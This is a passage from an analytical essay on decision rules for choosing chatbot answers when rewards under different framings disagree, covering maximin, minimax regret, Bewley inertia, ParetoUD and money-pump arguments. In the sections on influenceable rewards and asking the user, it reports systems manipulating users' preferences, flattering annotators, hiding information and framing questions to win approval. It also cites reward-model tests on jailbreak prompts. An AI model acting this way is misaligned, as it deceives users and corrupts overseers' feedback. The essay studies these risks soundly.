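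The Bradley-Terry model measures every reward gap in log-odds, an apparent common unit. The gaps are larger in frames where people choose more consistently, so averaging rewards across frames gives those frames more weight. That makes sense if people choose consistently because they care about the difference between the options. But a frame can also make choices more consistent by misleading everyone in the same way, as a prominent but arbitrary earlier score might, and the average would then give the most weight to the least trustworthy frame.

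## Choosing when the candidate rewards disagree

Dominance does not depend on how each frame's reward is scaled, but it often leaves several options undominated. Decision theorists have proposed various rules for choosing among them, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the data.

### Six rules

Regret measures how much an option x falls short of the best available option under a candidate reward r:

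$$\text{regret}(x, r) = \max_{y}\, r(y) - r(x)$$

| Rule | Which options it selects |
|---|---|
| Strict dominance | An option that is better than every alternative under every candidate |
| Maximality | Every undominated option |
| E-admissibility | Every option that is best, or tied for best, under at least one candidate |
| Maximin | The option whose lowest reward across the candidates is highest |
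| Minimax regret | The option whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest |
| Averaging | The option with the highest average reward, given a weight for each candidate |

If one option dominates every alternative, the choice is easy, but usually none does. Being undominated is a far weaker property. If a single candidate reward ranks an option first, no alternative can dominate it, even if every other candidate ranks it last. We therefore learn little about how good an answer is from knowing that it is undominated.

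### Four answers under two frames

Suppose the system can give one of four answers, and we know each answer's reward under two frames.

| Answer | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Lowest reward | Regret in frame 1 | Regret in frame 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.00 |
| B | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.65 |
| C | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.35 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.00 |

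A dominates D, and no other answer dominates anything. Strict dominance therefore selects nothing, and maximality selects A, B and C.

What E-admissibility selects depends on whether the candidates include mixtures of the two frames' rewards. If they don't, it selects only B and C, because A comes second in both frames. If they do, it also selects A. With weight θ on frame 1, A's reward is always 3, B's is 1.9 + 1.5θ and C's is 3.1 − 1.5θ, so A is best when θ is between about 0.07 and 0.73. A person choosing from all four answers would pick B in frame 1 and C in frame 2, never A. Preferring A therefore requires accepting that a compromise between the frames can be a reasonable standard even though nobody chooses by it.

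Maximin, minimax regret and an equally weighted average all select A. But the verdict depends on how we scale the frames. Multiplying every reward in frame 1 by 4 changes none of the choices that frame predicts:

| Answer | Frame 1, rescaled | Frame 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
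| D | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Maximin now selects C, and minimax regret and the average both select B. Maximality still selects A, B and C, and so does E-admissibility with mixtures.

Minimax regret is a little less sensitive to scale than maximin. Adding 10 to every reward in frame 1 leaves all the regrets the same but makes frame 2 the worst case for every answer, so maximin switches to C. However, minimax regret depends on which answers are available. With the original rewards, adding a fifth answer that gets 5 in frame 1 and 0 in frame 2 raises A's largest regret to 2.0 and B's only to 1.6. Minimax regret then switches from A to B, although nobody would give the new answer.

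Minimax regret can also favor randomizing. With the original four answers, a policy that gives A 80% of the time and B the other 20% has an expected regret of 0.32 in each frame, below A's maximum of 0.4. Randomizing is awkward for a developer who wants the chatbot to answer a question the same way each time.

### Undominated options that no candidate ranks first

If A becomes unavailable, no remaining option dominates D, because B has a lower reward than D in frame 2 and C has a lower reward than D in frame 1. Maximin selects D, because its lowest reward is 2.0, compared with 1.9 for B and 1.6 for C. Yet D is not the best option under any weighting of the frames. Tossing a coin between B and C gives an expected reward of 2.5 in both frames, which is more than D's reward in either. The coin toss therefore beats D under any weighting, and at least one of B and C does as well as the coin toss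 or better.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a similar example in which the uncertainty is about probabilities rather than rewards. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%, and a person must choose one of six bets. Maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 however the coin lands. No probability in the range makes this the best bet, and choosing at random between two of the others, with the right odds, gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

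Robust ordinal regression ranks options on several criteria by taking a few comparisons that a person has made and considering every scoring function that reproduces them. One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if all of these functions score it at least as high, and *possibly* preferred if at least one does. In the earlier example with an accuracy weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the answer (3,3) is necessarily preferred to (4,1), while (3,3) and (4,2) are each possibly preferred to the other.

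An undominated option is one that is possibly preferred to each alternative, but the function that favors it may differ from one alternative to the next. E-admissibility requires a single function that favors it over all of them:

$$\text{undominated: } \forall y\; \exists r\;\; r(x) \ge r(y) \qquad\qquad \text{E-admissible: } \exists r\; \forall y\;\; r(x) \ge r(y)$$

D can be preferred to B only if frame 1's weight is below about 0.07, and to C only if that weight is above about 0.73, so no single weight allows D to be preferred to both.

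Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is undominated, and that the two rules agree when there are only two options or when the chooser can randomize. A maximin option is always undominated but need not be E-admissible, as D shows. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) derives both maximality and E-admissibility from axioms, and calls them "fundamentally different" when there is more than one candidate.

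Troffaes sees an advantage in E-admissibility, because no random mixture of alternatives can dominate an option it selects, but does not endorse one rule for every purpose. As evidence shrinks the candidate set, E-admissibility and maximality keep the same options or drop some. Maximin usually selects a single option even when the chooser knows nothing, so a single selection does not show that the evidence supports it.

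Both rules ignore how much better one option is than another. In the original example, switching from A to B gains 0.4 in frame 1 and loses 1.1 in frame 2, but dominance would treat the pair the same way if the gain were 0.01 and the loss 100. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object that keeping only the undominated options discards a lot of information when the rankings come from underlying scores. They suggest collecting data on the strength of each preference while people answer. That would help a developer compare gains within a frame, but comparing a gain in one frame with a loss in another still requires a common scale.

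### Finding every policy that could be best

With four answers we can check each one. A system that makes a series of decisions has far more policies to consider, because a policy specifies an action for every situation. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) studies this problem when the reward is known only to satisfy a set of linear inequalities, such as those derived from a user's responses to questions.

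They call a policy "nondominated" if it is optimal under some candidate reward, which is the definition of E-admissibility. This is equivalent to "undominated" if the system can randomize between policies and the candidate rewards include all their mixtures. Without randomization, D would be undominated in the menu of B, C and D, but not "nondominated", because it isn't optimal under any candidate reward.

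They choose among policies by minimax regret. If f and g are policies and V(f, r) is the expected total reward of f under r, the problem is

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{g}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \big[\, V(g, r) - V(f, r) \,\big]$$

We can read this as a game in which the system picks f, and an adversary then picks the reward r and the rival policy g that maximize f's regret. The adversary's best choice of g is optimal under r, so the system only has to compare f with nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier prefer this rule to maximin, which they find too conservative. A policy has regret only when another policy would have done better under the same reward. Regret also shows how much the system could gain by learning more about the reward, which helps it decide what to ask the user next.

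Their algorithm for finding the nondominated policies starts with a policy that is optimal under an arbitrary candidate reward. It then looks for a single action change that would produce a policy better than every one found so far under some candidate reward. When it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward to the list and repeats the search. If no such change exists, the list is complete.

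The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward. The next table gives averages over 20 random problems with 64 states each.

| Numbers describing the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Adding states had much less effect. When two numbers described the reward, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from 3 to 11. Xu and Mannor showed in 2009 that finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

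Later work reduced the computation needed. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, divide the set of rewards into regions, each with its own optimal policy, and find new policies by crossing from one region to the next. Their method's running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies, and it was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, keep only some of the nondominated policies. Each answer from the user shrinks the set of candidate rewards, so the system can delete policies that can no longer be best and replace them with more relevant ones. In one test, 500 policies reduced the error in the best achievable reward to well under 1% of its initial value.

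These methods would not carry over directly to a chatbot's reward model, which depends on far more than eight numbers. But a developer who wants to pick the best of a few finished answers doesn't need them. Ten answers under four frames require 40 scores, and justifying those scores is harder than calculating the regrets from them, which is simple arithmetic.

### An estimate when even the sign is unknown

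Lazzati and Metelli apply the minimax idea to any use of a learned reward. Let L(r, x) be the loss from output x if r is the true reward. They choose

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; L(r, x)$$

If x is a policy and the loss is how far x falls short of the best policy, this is minimax regret. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. Its output x is a number, and the loss is |x − Δ(r)|, where Δ(r) is the first policy's expected total reward minus the second's.

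The problem is easier because Δ is linear in the reward. A policy's expected total is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy collects it. Comparisons between policies or between stretches of behavior give linear constraints on the reward, and demonstrations by a nearly optimal expert give convex ones. An algorithm can therefore find the smallest and largest values of Δ, which we can call m and M, without getting stuck at a merely local solution. The best estimate is the midpoint and the worst-case error is half the width:

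$$x^* = \frac{M + m}{2}, \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \frac{M - m}{2}$$

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road scattered with balls, squares and triangles. An imaginary user, Alice, values passing these objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The system isn't given these values and has to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. It receives six pieces of feedback consistent with her values: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual drives.

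Given this feedback, Δ could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate is 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true value is 0.39, so the actual error is 0.19. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the candidate set could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

The feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers. Some candidate rewards favor steering right and others favor steering left, so neither policy dominates the other. Minimax regret selects steering right, because steering right could be worse for Alice by at most 0.62, while steering left could be worse by up to 1.02. With two options, this rule always agrees with the sign of the midpoint of the range of possible differences in value.

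That verdict is correct for Alice's actual values, but the same six pieces of feedback could have come from someone who prefers steering left. The size of the possible losses also depends on the scale the analyst allows. Lazzati and Metelli limit each reward to between 0 and 1. Without a limit, we could multiply a candidate that satisfies the comparisons by any positive number, and the possible losses would grow with it. A developer who reports only the estimate of 0.20 would therefore hide that the feedback leaves its sign unsettled and that its size depends on an assumed scale. Reporting the interval as well would at least show that the sign is unsettled.

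### Acting on low rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a statistical approach to the same conflict. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. The spread represents hidden context, such as differences between annotators, and it does not disappear as the developer collects more data. In one version the distribution is normal, and the probability that answer a beats answer b is

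$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where μ is an answer's average reward, σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels.

A cautious system can then rank answers by a low quantile of their reward, such as the value that the reward has only a 1% chance of falling below. This is a softer form of maximin. Suppose one answer's reward has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first answer has the higher reward in 84% of comparisons, but its 1% quantile is −0.33 and the second's is 0.53, so the system gives the second.

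Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF. Annotators labeled one part of this dataset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. For each jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot), the researchers checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
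|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Acting on the low quantile more than halved the failure rate of the version with fixed levels, without reducing accuracy. It worked because helpful but harmful answers have widely spread rewards. The test measured only which answers the reward models prefer, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave. It also doesn't show how well the method handles framing effects, because helpfulness and harmlessness are different criteria, not two frames for the same one.

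A separate reward distribution for each answer omits which rewards come from the same frame, which can make it impossible to tell whether one answer dominates another. Suppose X has a reward of 2 in frame 1 and 4 in frame 2, while Y has 1 and 3. X dominates Y. If Y's rewards were 3 and 1 instead, its distribution would be the same, but X would no longer dominate it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) similarly objects that distributional preference learning loses track of which judgments came from the same annotator. A developer who knows only the range of each answer's rewards can be sure that one answer dominates another only if the first answer's lowest reward is above the second's highest. Troffaes calls this stricter test interval dominance.

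Several later methods also use distributions of rewards. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) estimates the quantiles directly, so the distribution can have more than one peak, as it might when two frames conflict. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) lets the distribution change with the observed circumstances and uses it to make risk-averse decisions. In a simulated ridesharing service, this reduced the average surprise after a decision by a factor of up to 25 compared with the leading risk-averse alternatives. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) drops the single reward scale and treats training as a game between policies, each averse to risk in how its answers fare against the other's.

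Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and maximin are two ends of one formula. They replace an uncertain reward r with

$$\tilde{r} = -\frac{1}{k} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-kr}\right]$$

where k, in the notation used here, sets the degree of caution. As k approaches zero the result approaches the average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest possible reward. If the reward has a normal distribution, the formula reduces to μ − kσ²/2, which penalizes an answer for the variance of its reward. By default, Hahami and colleagues set k to 1 divided by the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a heavier penalty means less caution about the reward. They note that the two settings have different roles and need not be linked.

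In the four-answer example, with equal weight on the frames, B's score falls from 2.65 to 2.39 when k is 1 and to 2.04 when k is 5. As k grows, the score approaches 1.9, so a sufficiently cautious system ranks B below D, whose score is always 2. The variance penalty is a poor approximation here, since when k is 5 it gives B a score of 1.24, which is lower than B's reward in either frame.

Developers often estimate the spread by training several reward models and comparing their scores. This measures disagreement between models, not between frames. Models trained on the same pooled labels may all learn the same framing effect and agree on the wrong ranking. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models can fail in the same ways, and that taking the lowest score can work less well than averaging when the models are too few or too similar.

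### Frames that agree for incompatible reasons

All of these rules accept a comparison if every candidate supports it. Economists who study group decisions have found that such agreement can be misleading, a problem they call spurious unanimity. It can occur when people disagree about both the facts and what they want, and the two disagreements cancel out.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe two politicians considering a reform. The existing policy is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither is willing to say that the existing policy is at least as good as the reform, and their reasons depend on opposite guesses about the facts. The reform would be worth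 10 to Ann if the probability were 80%, and 10 to Bob if it were 20%. But their average payoff from the reform is −20 whatever the probability, so giving them equal weight clearly favors the existing policy.

Frames could produce the same pattern in one person. Suppose annotators compare a detailed and a brief answer about the dose of a drug, and two wordings of the instructions suggest different things about the user without giving evidence. Under frame 1, they assume a 90% chance that the user is a doctor, and they think detail helps doctors but harms patients. Under frame 2, they assume a 90% chance that the user is a patient, and they think detail helps patients but hinders doctors. If the benefit and the harm are both worth 1, the detailed answer is ahead by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in each frame, so an agreement filter would keep the pair. Yet combining the values from frame 1 with the beliefs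 from frame 2 puts the brief answer ahead by 0.8.

This would not necessarily be a problem for Bernheim and Rangel, because P* is meant to respect choices without a theory of the reasons behind them. It is also no problem if only the values differ between frames. A positive gap in each frame then means that every mixture of the frames' values also favors the detailed answer. Agreement for different reasons makes that conclusion more secure, since it holds whichever set of values is right. The objection succeeds only when the frames also change beliefs about the facts, because at least one of those beliefs must then be wrong. Bernheim and Taubinsky's rule for excluding choices based on a misunderstanding could apply, but the choices do not reverse between frames, so an analyst would lack the usual reason to look for a misunderstanding.

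Kurata and Nakamura follow earlier work in respecting agreement only where people's tastes do not conflict. For preference data, this would require knowing annotators' reasons for their choices. Asking them may not reveal those reasons, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had not made. A better check is to supply the missing fact and repeat the comparison. The two frames seemed to agree in this case, but if the developer tells annotators that 70% of the users are doctors, the detailed answer is ahead by 0.4 under the values from frame 1 and behind by 0.4 under those from frame 2.

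## Keeping to the status quo unless a change is better under every frame

When no option dominates all the others, a system can also leave things as they are. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, built an economic theory on this idea. It describes people who can't settle on one probability for an event and therefore judge each option under a whole set of probabilities. They prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them, which leaves many pairs unranked. Bewley then adds an assumption called inertia: there is a status quo, and people leave it only for something they prefer. With candidate rewards in place of probabilities and s as the status quo option, a system replaces s with x only if

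$$r(x) > r(s) \text{ for every } r \in \mathcal{R}$$

This rule lets us accept a change without judging which frame is right, because the change must be better under every admissible frame. Someone who trusts only frame 1 and someone who trusts only frame 2 will both approve of it. The rule also doesn't require a common scale for comparing rewards across frames. A series of accepted changes can't lead back to its starting point, since each one raises the reward under every frame.

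Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption", not a requirement of rationality. Someone who moved to an option unranked against the status quo would be just as rational. The arguments for inertia are practical. Without it, choices between unranked options would be arbitrary, and people would change their plans more often. Inertia also fits some behavior that standard theory explains poorly. In that theory, two people who disagree about an event's probability should be willing to bet on it, but Bewley notes that betting is uncommon outside casinos and racetracks. Inertia fits this because a person with inertia bets only if the bet looks good under every probability they consider.

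### How one frame can block a change

In the four-answer example, A is worth 3.0 under both frames, B is worth 3.4 under frame 1 and 1.9 under frame 2, C is worth 1.6 and 3.1, and D is worth 2.0 under both. Suppose C is the status quo. Switching to A would gain 1.4 under frame 1 but lose 0.1 under frame 2, so a system that follows Bewley's rule keeps C.

This looks like a bad bargain, though calling it one assumes a common scale for the two frames. A critic of the rule needs only a rough idea of that scale, because switching to A is worthwhile on balance unless a point under frame 2 is worth at least 14 points under frame 1.

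C is the best answer under frame 2, so no alternative can replace it. Adding frames makes it more likely that at least one will block a change. If a change has an independent 90% chance of being better under each of ten frames, it is better under all ten only 35% of the time.

### Which status quo?

A developer who applies the rule to a chatbot could treat at least three things as the status quo: doing nothing (giving no answer), the present policy (whatever the current chatbot would answer), or the reference model (the starting model that the training penalty keeps the chatbot close to). Suppose no answer is worth 1.0 under both frames, the present policy gives C, and the reference model gives D.

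| Status quo | Worth under frames 1 and 2 | Answers better under both frames | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1.0 and 1.0 | A, B, C and D | A, B or C |
| Present policy (C) | 1.6 and 3.1 | None | C |
| Reference model (D) | 2.0 and 2.0 | A | A |

The first result omits D because A dominates it. When the status quo is bad, nearly everything improves on it, and the developer still has to choose between A, B and C by some other rule. When the status quo is good under even one frame, the system may never leave it. Whoever picks the status quo therefore strongly influences the outcome.

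The order of the proposals can matter too. If the system starts with no answer, it adopts whichever of A and C it considers first and then refuses the other. This happens only if each accepted change becomes the new status quo, and Bewley's three versions of inertia differ on that point. In the first, new options arrive by surprise and people compare them with whatever they were already planning, so an accepted option becomes the new status quo. In the second, people foresee the new options and compare using each one with not using it, so the status quo need not change. In the third, people can't plan for everything, so they make approximate plans and drop them only for an improvement.

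Doing nothing isn't neutral. A user who asks about the dose of a drug and gets no answer still has to decide how much to take. Being the status quo can also be a frame, as it is for employees whose pension choices follow the default. Their choices conflict across defaults, so an employer who applies the inertia rule leaves them with the existing default. The rule then reproduces the framing effect that made their choices hard to interpret. In Goldin and Reck's pension data, this group makes up about 37% of employees if nobody went against the default.

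### When the system can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a similar rule for AI systems that affect people's preferences. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step and collects rewards. Their version adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's action a affects both the next state of the world s and the next θ:

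$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. These reward functions resemble the rewards of different frames, except that the system's behavior determines which of them arise.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The original Bob gives each showing a score of −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist gives it +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If the system maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so with any horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

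Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have. The table's third column applies each definition to Bob over more than two steps, assuming he does not start out as a conspiracy theorist.

| Objective | Reward function that judges each step | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current one | Converts him | Favors making people easier to satisfy |
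| Final reward | The one they end up with | Converts him | Ignores what they wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The one they started with | None | Can lock in their starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | None | Gives up on helping them improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but the system may not alter how it evolves | None | May permit little beyond inaction |
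| Myopic reward | The current one, looking only one step ahead | None | Limits the system and still allows quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | One chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | All those they could come to have | None | May permit only inaction |

Judging by the initial reward looks safe for Bob unless he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, in which case the system works to keep him one. Such a system can also change people's preferences in order to satisfy them. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

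Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that optimizes only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it still has one to serve clickbait, which raises engagement now and reduces the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods resemble the first two rows. Recommender systems trained on clicks use users' judgments in the moment. Ordinary RLHF has annotators judge an answer after reading it, which rewards a chatbot for flattering them or hiding information. Because the chatbot writes the answer, it can partly create the frame in which annotators judge that answer.

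ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only when it is "unambiguously desirable". A policy π must be at least as good as the inaction policy under every reachable reward function:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \text{ for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ. The system then picks a policy from this set such that any other policy in the set that does better under one reward function does worse under another. This is close to Bewley's rule with inaction as the status quo, except that it accepts ties.

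Showing Bob conspiracy theories k times changes the total by −100k under one reward function and by +100k under the other, so every policy except doing nothing fails the test. The same happens whenever, for each thing the system could do, at least one reachable version of the person would rather it had done nothing.

The set Θ makes this likely, because it includes versions of the person that only the system's influence would bring about. Suppose the system could teach Bob to check sources, which is worth 50 to him now and −50 to the conspiracy theorist he could become. ParetoUD forbids the lesson, even if Bob would never become a conspiracy theorist. The developer could remove that version of Bob from Θ, but would then have to judge which of Bob's possible preferences count, which ParetoUD was supposed to make unnecessary. The developer can't make that judgment from the numbers alone, because,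 as Carroll and colleagues point out, the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. For instance, a drinker might hate the first session of a treatment program and be glad of every later one.

ParetoUD permits influence that all versions of the person welcome, which might include the influence of a good tutor. Where it permits nothing, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all. They also acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. For a recommender system, it might mean showing posts in date order or showing no posts.

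*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from ParetoUD that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality". This is true in Bob's case but not in general, since some changes are good for every version of a person. The paper's alternative starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers need standards for judging it.

### Asking the person

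A system that can't rank its options could ask the user instead of acting. Whether this helps depends on why the candidate rewards disagree.

Suppose one of the two rewards in the four-answer example describes the user, and the system only lacks information about which one. The user knows which answer they want, so if asked, they would choose B and get 3.4 under the first reward, or choose C and get 3.1 under the second. Asking is therefore better than giving A, which gets 3.0 under either reward, as long as the question itself lowers the user's reward by less than 0.1.

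Suppose the two rewards belong to two frames, and the user's choice depends on how the system asks. They choose B when asked in frame 1 and C when asked in frame 2, but B is worth only 1.9 by frame 2's reward, and C only 1.6 by frame 1's. Neither improves on A under both frames. If the system picks the frame at random, the expected reward is 2.5 by either frame's reward, so asking is worse than giving A, whichever frame is right.

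The system also chooses how to frame its questions. If its training rewards final approval, it has an incentive to use the frame that favors the answer it already planned to give. Asking under both frames would reveal the conflict, but any question asking the user to settle it would have a frame of its own. The same difficulty arises when preferences change over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her fast food. If the assistant asks her which instruction to follow, it learns only what she wants now.

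The system can still usefully ask about facts, such as whether the user is a doctor. It can also let people say that they can't compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues consider the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it doesn't allow that reply.

An answer of "no preference" could mean either a tie or an unranked pair. To tell them apart, the system can slightly improve one option and ask again, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) calls the small improvement test. But the follow-up question is also framed, and someone might rank the options when they are presented in one order but not in the other.

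### Trading down to something worse

An older objection to incomplete rankings is that they allow a sequence of choices that leaves an agent worse off. Let A⁻ be answer A with a typo, worth 2.9 under both frames. An agent that has A can swap it for B, since the two are unranked, and then swap B for A⁻, since those are unranked too. It ends up with A⁻, which is worse than A under both frames. An agent that follows whichever frame it is in will make both swaps if it considers the first offer under frame 1 and the second under frame 2.

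*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses this case to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent knew it could keep A. If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational. The second swap isn't irrational, because by then the loss of A is a sunk cost. So giving up A is irrational, whatever the agent does next.

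By that conclusion, the agent should be cautious, but Gustafsson shows that somebody could exploit this caution. The agent starts with A and knows it will get up to four offers. A⁻⁻ is slightly worse than A⁻, and B⁻ is slightly worse than B, but every A-type answer is still unranked against every B-type answer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it declines | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
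| 1 | Gets A⁻ | Offer 2 | Accepts, because declining could lead to A⁻⁻ and can't lead to anything better than A⁻ |
| 2 | Gets A⁻⁻ | Offer 3 | Either, because declining leads to B |
| 3 | Gets B | Offer 4 | Accepts, because declining could lead to B⁻ and can't lead to anything better than B |
| 4 | Gets B⁻ | Keeps A | Either |

The agent works backwards from the last offer, as the last column shows, and accepts the first one. It ends up with A⁻ for certain, although it could have kept A by declining all four.

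In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that an agent can avoid such losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, for example, it refuses A⁻. In the four-offer sequence, an agent that declines A⁻ won't later accept A⁻⁻, and one that declines B won't accept B⁻, so the agent no longer has a reason to accept the first offer as a precaution. Thornley argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

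Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind because, if A⁻ is no worse than B, it is hard to see why choosing A⁻ should be irrational just because the agent once had A. But Thornley is asking how advanced AI systems will behave, not what rationality demands of them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this reply. A developer also has a good reason to adopt the policy, because they choose it before the first offer, when A is still available and is better than A⁻ under every frame. The drawback is that the system needs a record of what it has turned down, which a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh doesn't have.

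### Missing a gain

Inertia also prevents these losses, since an agent that leaves A only for something better under every frame will refuse B. But the same rule can make the agent miss gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. They have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, which they could later swap for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes anchovy, so they never get pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to commit in advance to trades that make their preferences complete.

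In a comment on the post, Thornley proposes comparing whole sequences instead. The agent rules out a sequence if another is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. The table shows where each policy can lead when the second offer is A⁻, and when it is A⁺, a slightly improved A.

| Policy | A to B to A⁻ | A to B to A⁺ | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take any undominated option at each step | A, B or A⁻ | A, B or A⁺ | Nothing more |
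| Apply inertia at each step | A | A | A status quo |
| Refuse anything worse than an option already turned down | A or B | A, B or A⁺ | A record of past options |
| Compare whole sequences | A or B | B or A⁺ | Knowledge of future offers as well |

An agent following Bewley's theory avoids the missed gain when it foresees the sequence of offers, because it then chooses a plan that no other plan dominates. Inertia causes the problem only when offers come as a surprise. But the agent can't ignore offers just because they are unlikely. In Bewley's example, someone plans as though insurance will never become available. If there is any chance that it will, however small, another plan is better under every probability the person considers.

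Wentworth objects that agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answers that they can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose A⁺ is worth 3.1 under both frames, and an agent with B has a 50% chance of being able to swap it for A⁺. If the agent would accept the swap, taking B now is worth 3.25 under frame 1 and 2.5 under frame 2. Taking B is therefore still unranked against A, so neither choice is a mistake.

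Thornley also shows that completing the ranking doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. There is a 50% chance that choosing B would have led to A⁺, a slightly improved A, and a 50% chance that choosing A would have led to B⁺, a slightly improved B. The chance that the agent misses an improvement on what it chose is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is. A fixed preference between A and B helps only if one of these improvements is more likely to be available than the other.

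### Choices that gradually fill in the ranking

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that, under fairly broad assumptions, an agent with a policy of this kind never accepts a foreseeable loss or misses a foreseeable gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. At each step, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and follows any that was not dominated earlier by another of these plans.

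The remaining worry is that the agent will gradually start acting as if its ranking were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. If it gives up A for B and then gets a surprise offer of A⁻, it will always refuse. It therefore behaves as if it preferred B to A⁻, although the two are unranked. But Petersen proves that if the options on offer are all unranked against one another and nothing else dominates any of them, the choice between them stays open, however many new offers have arrived.

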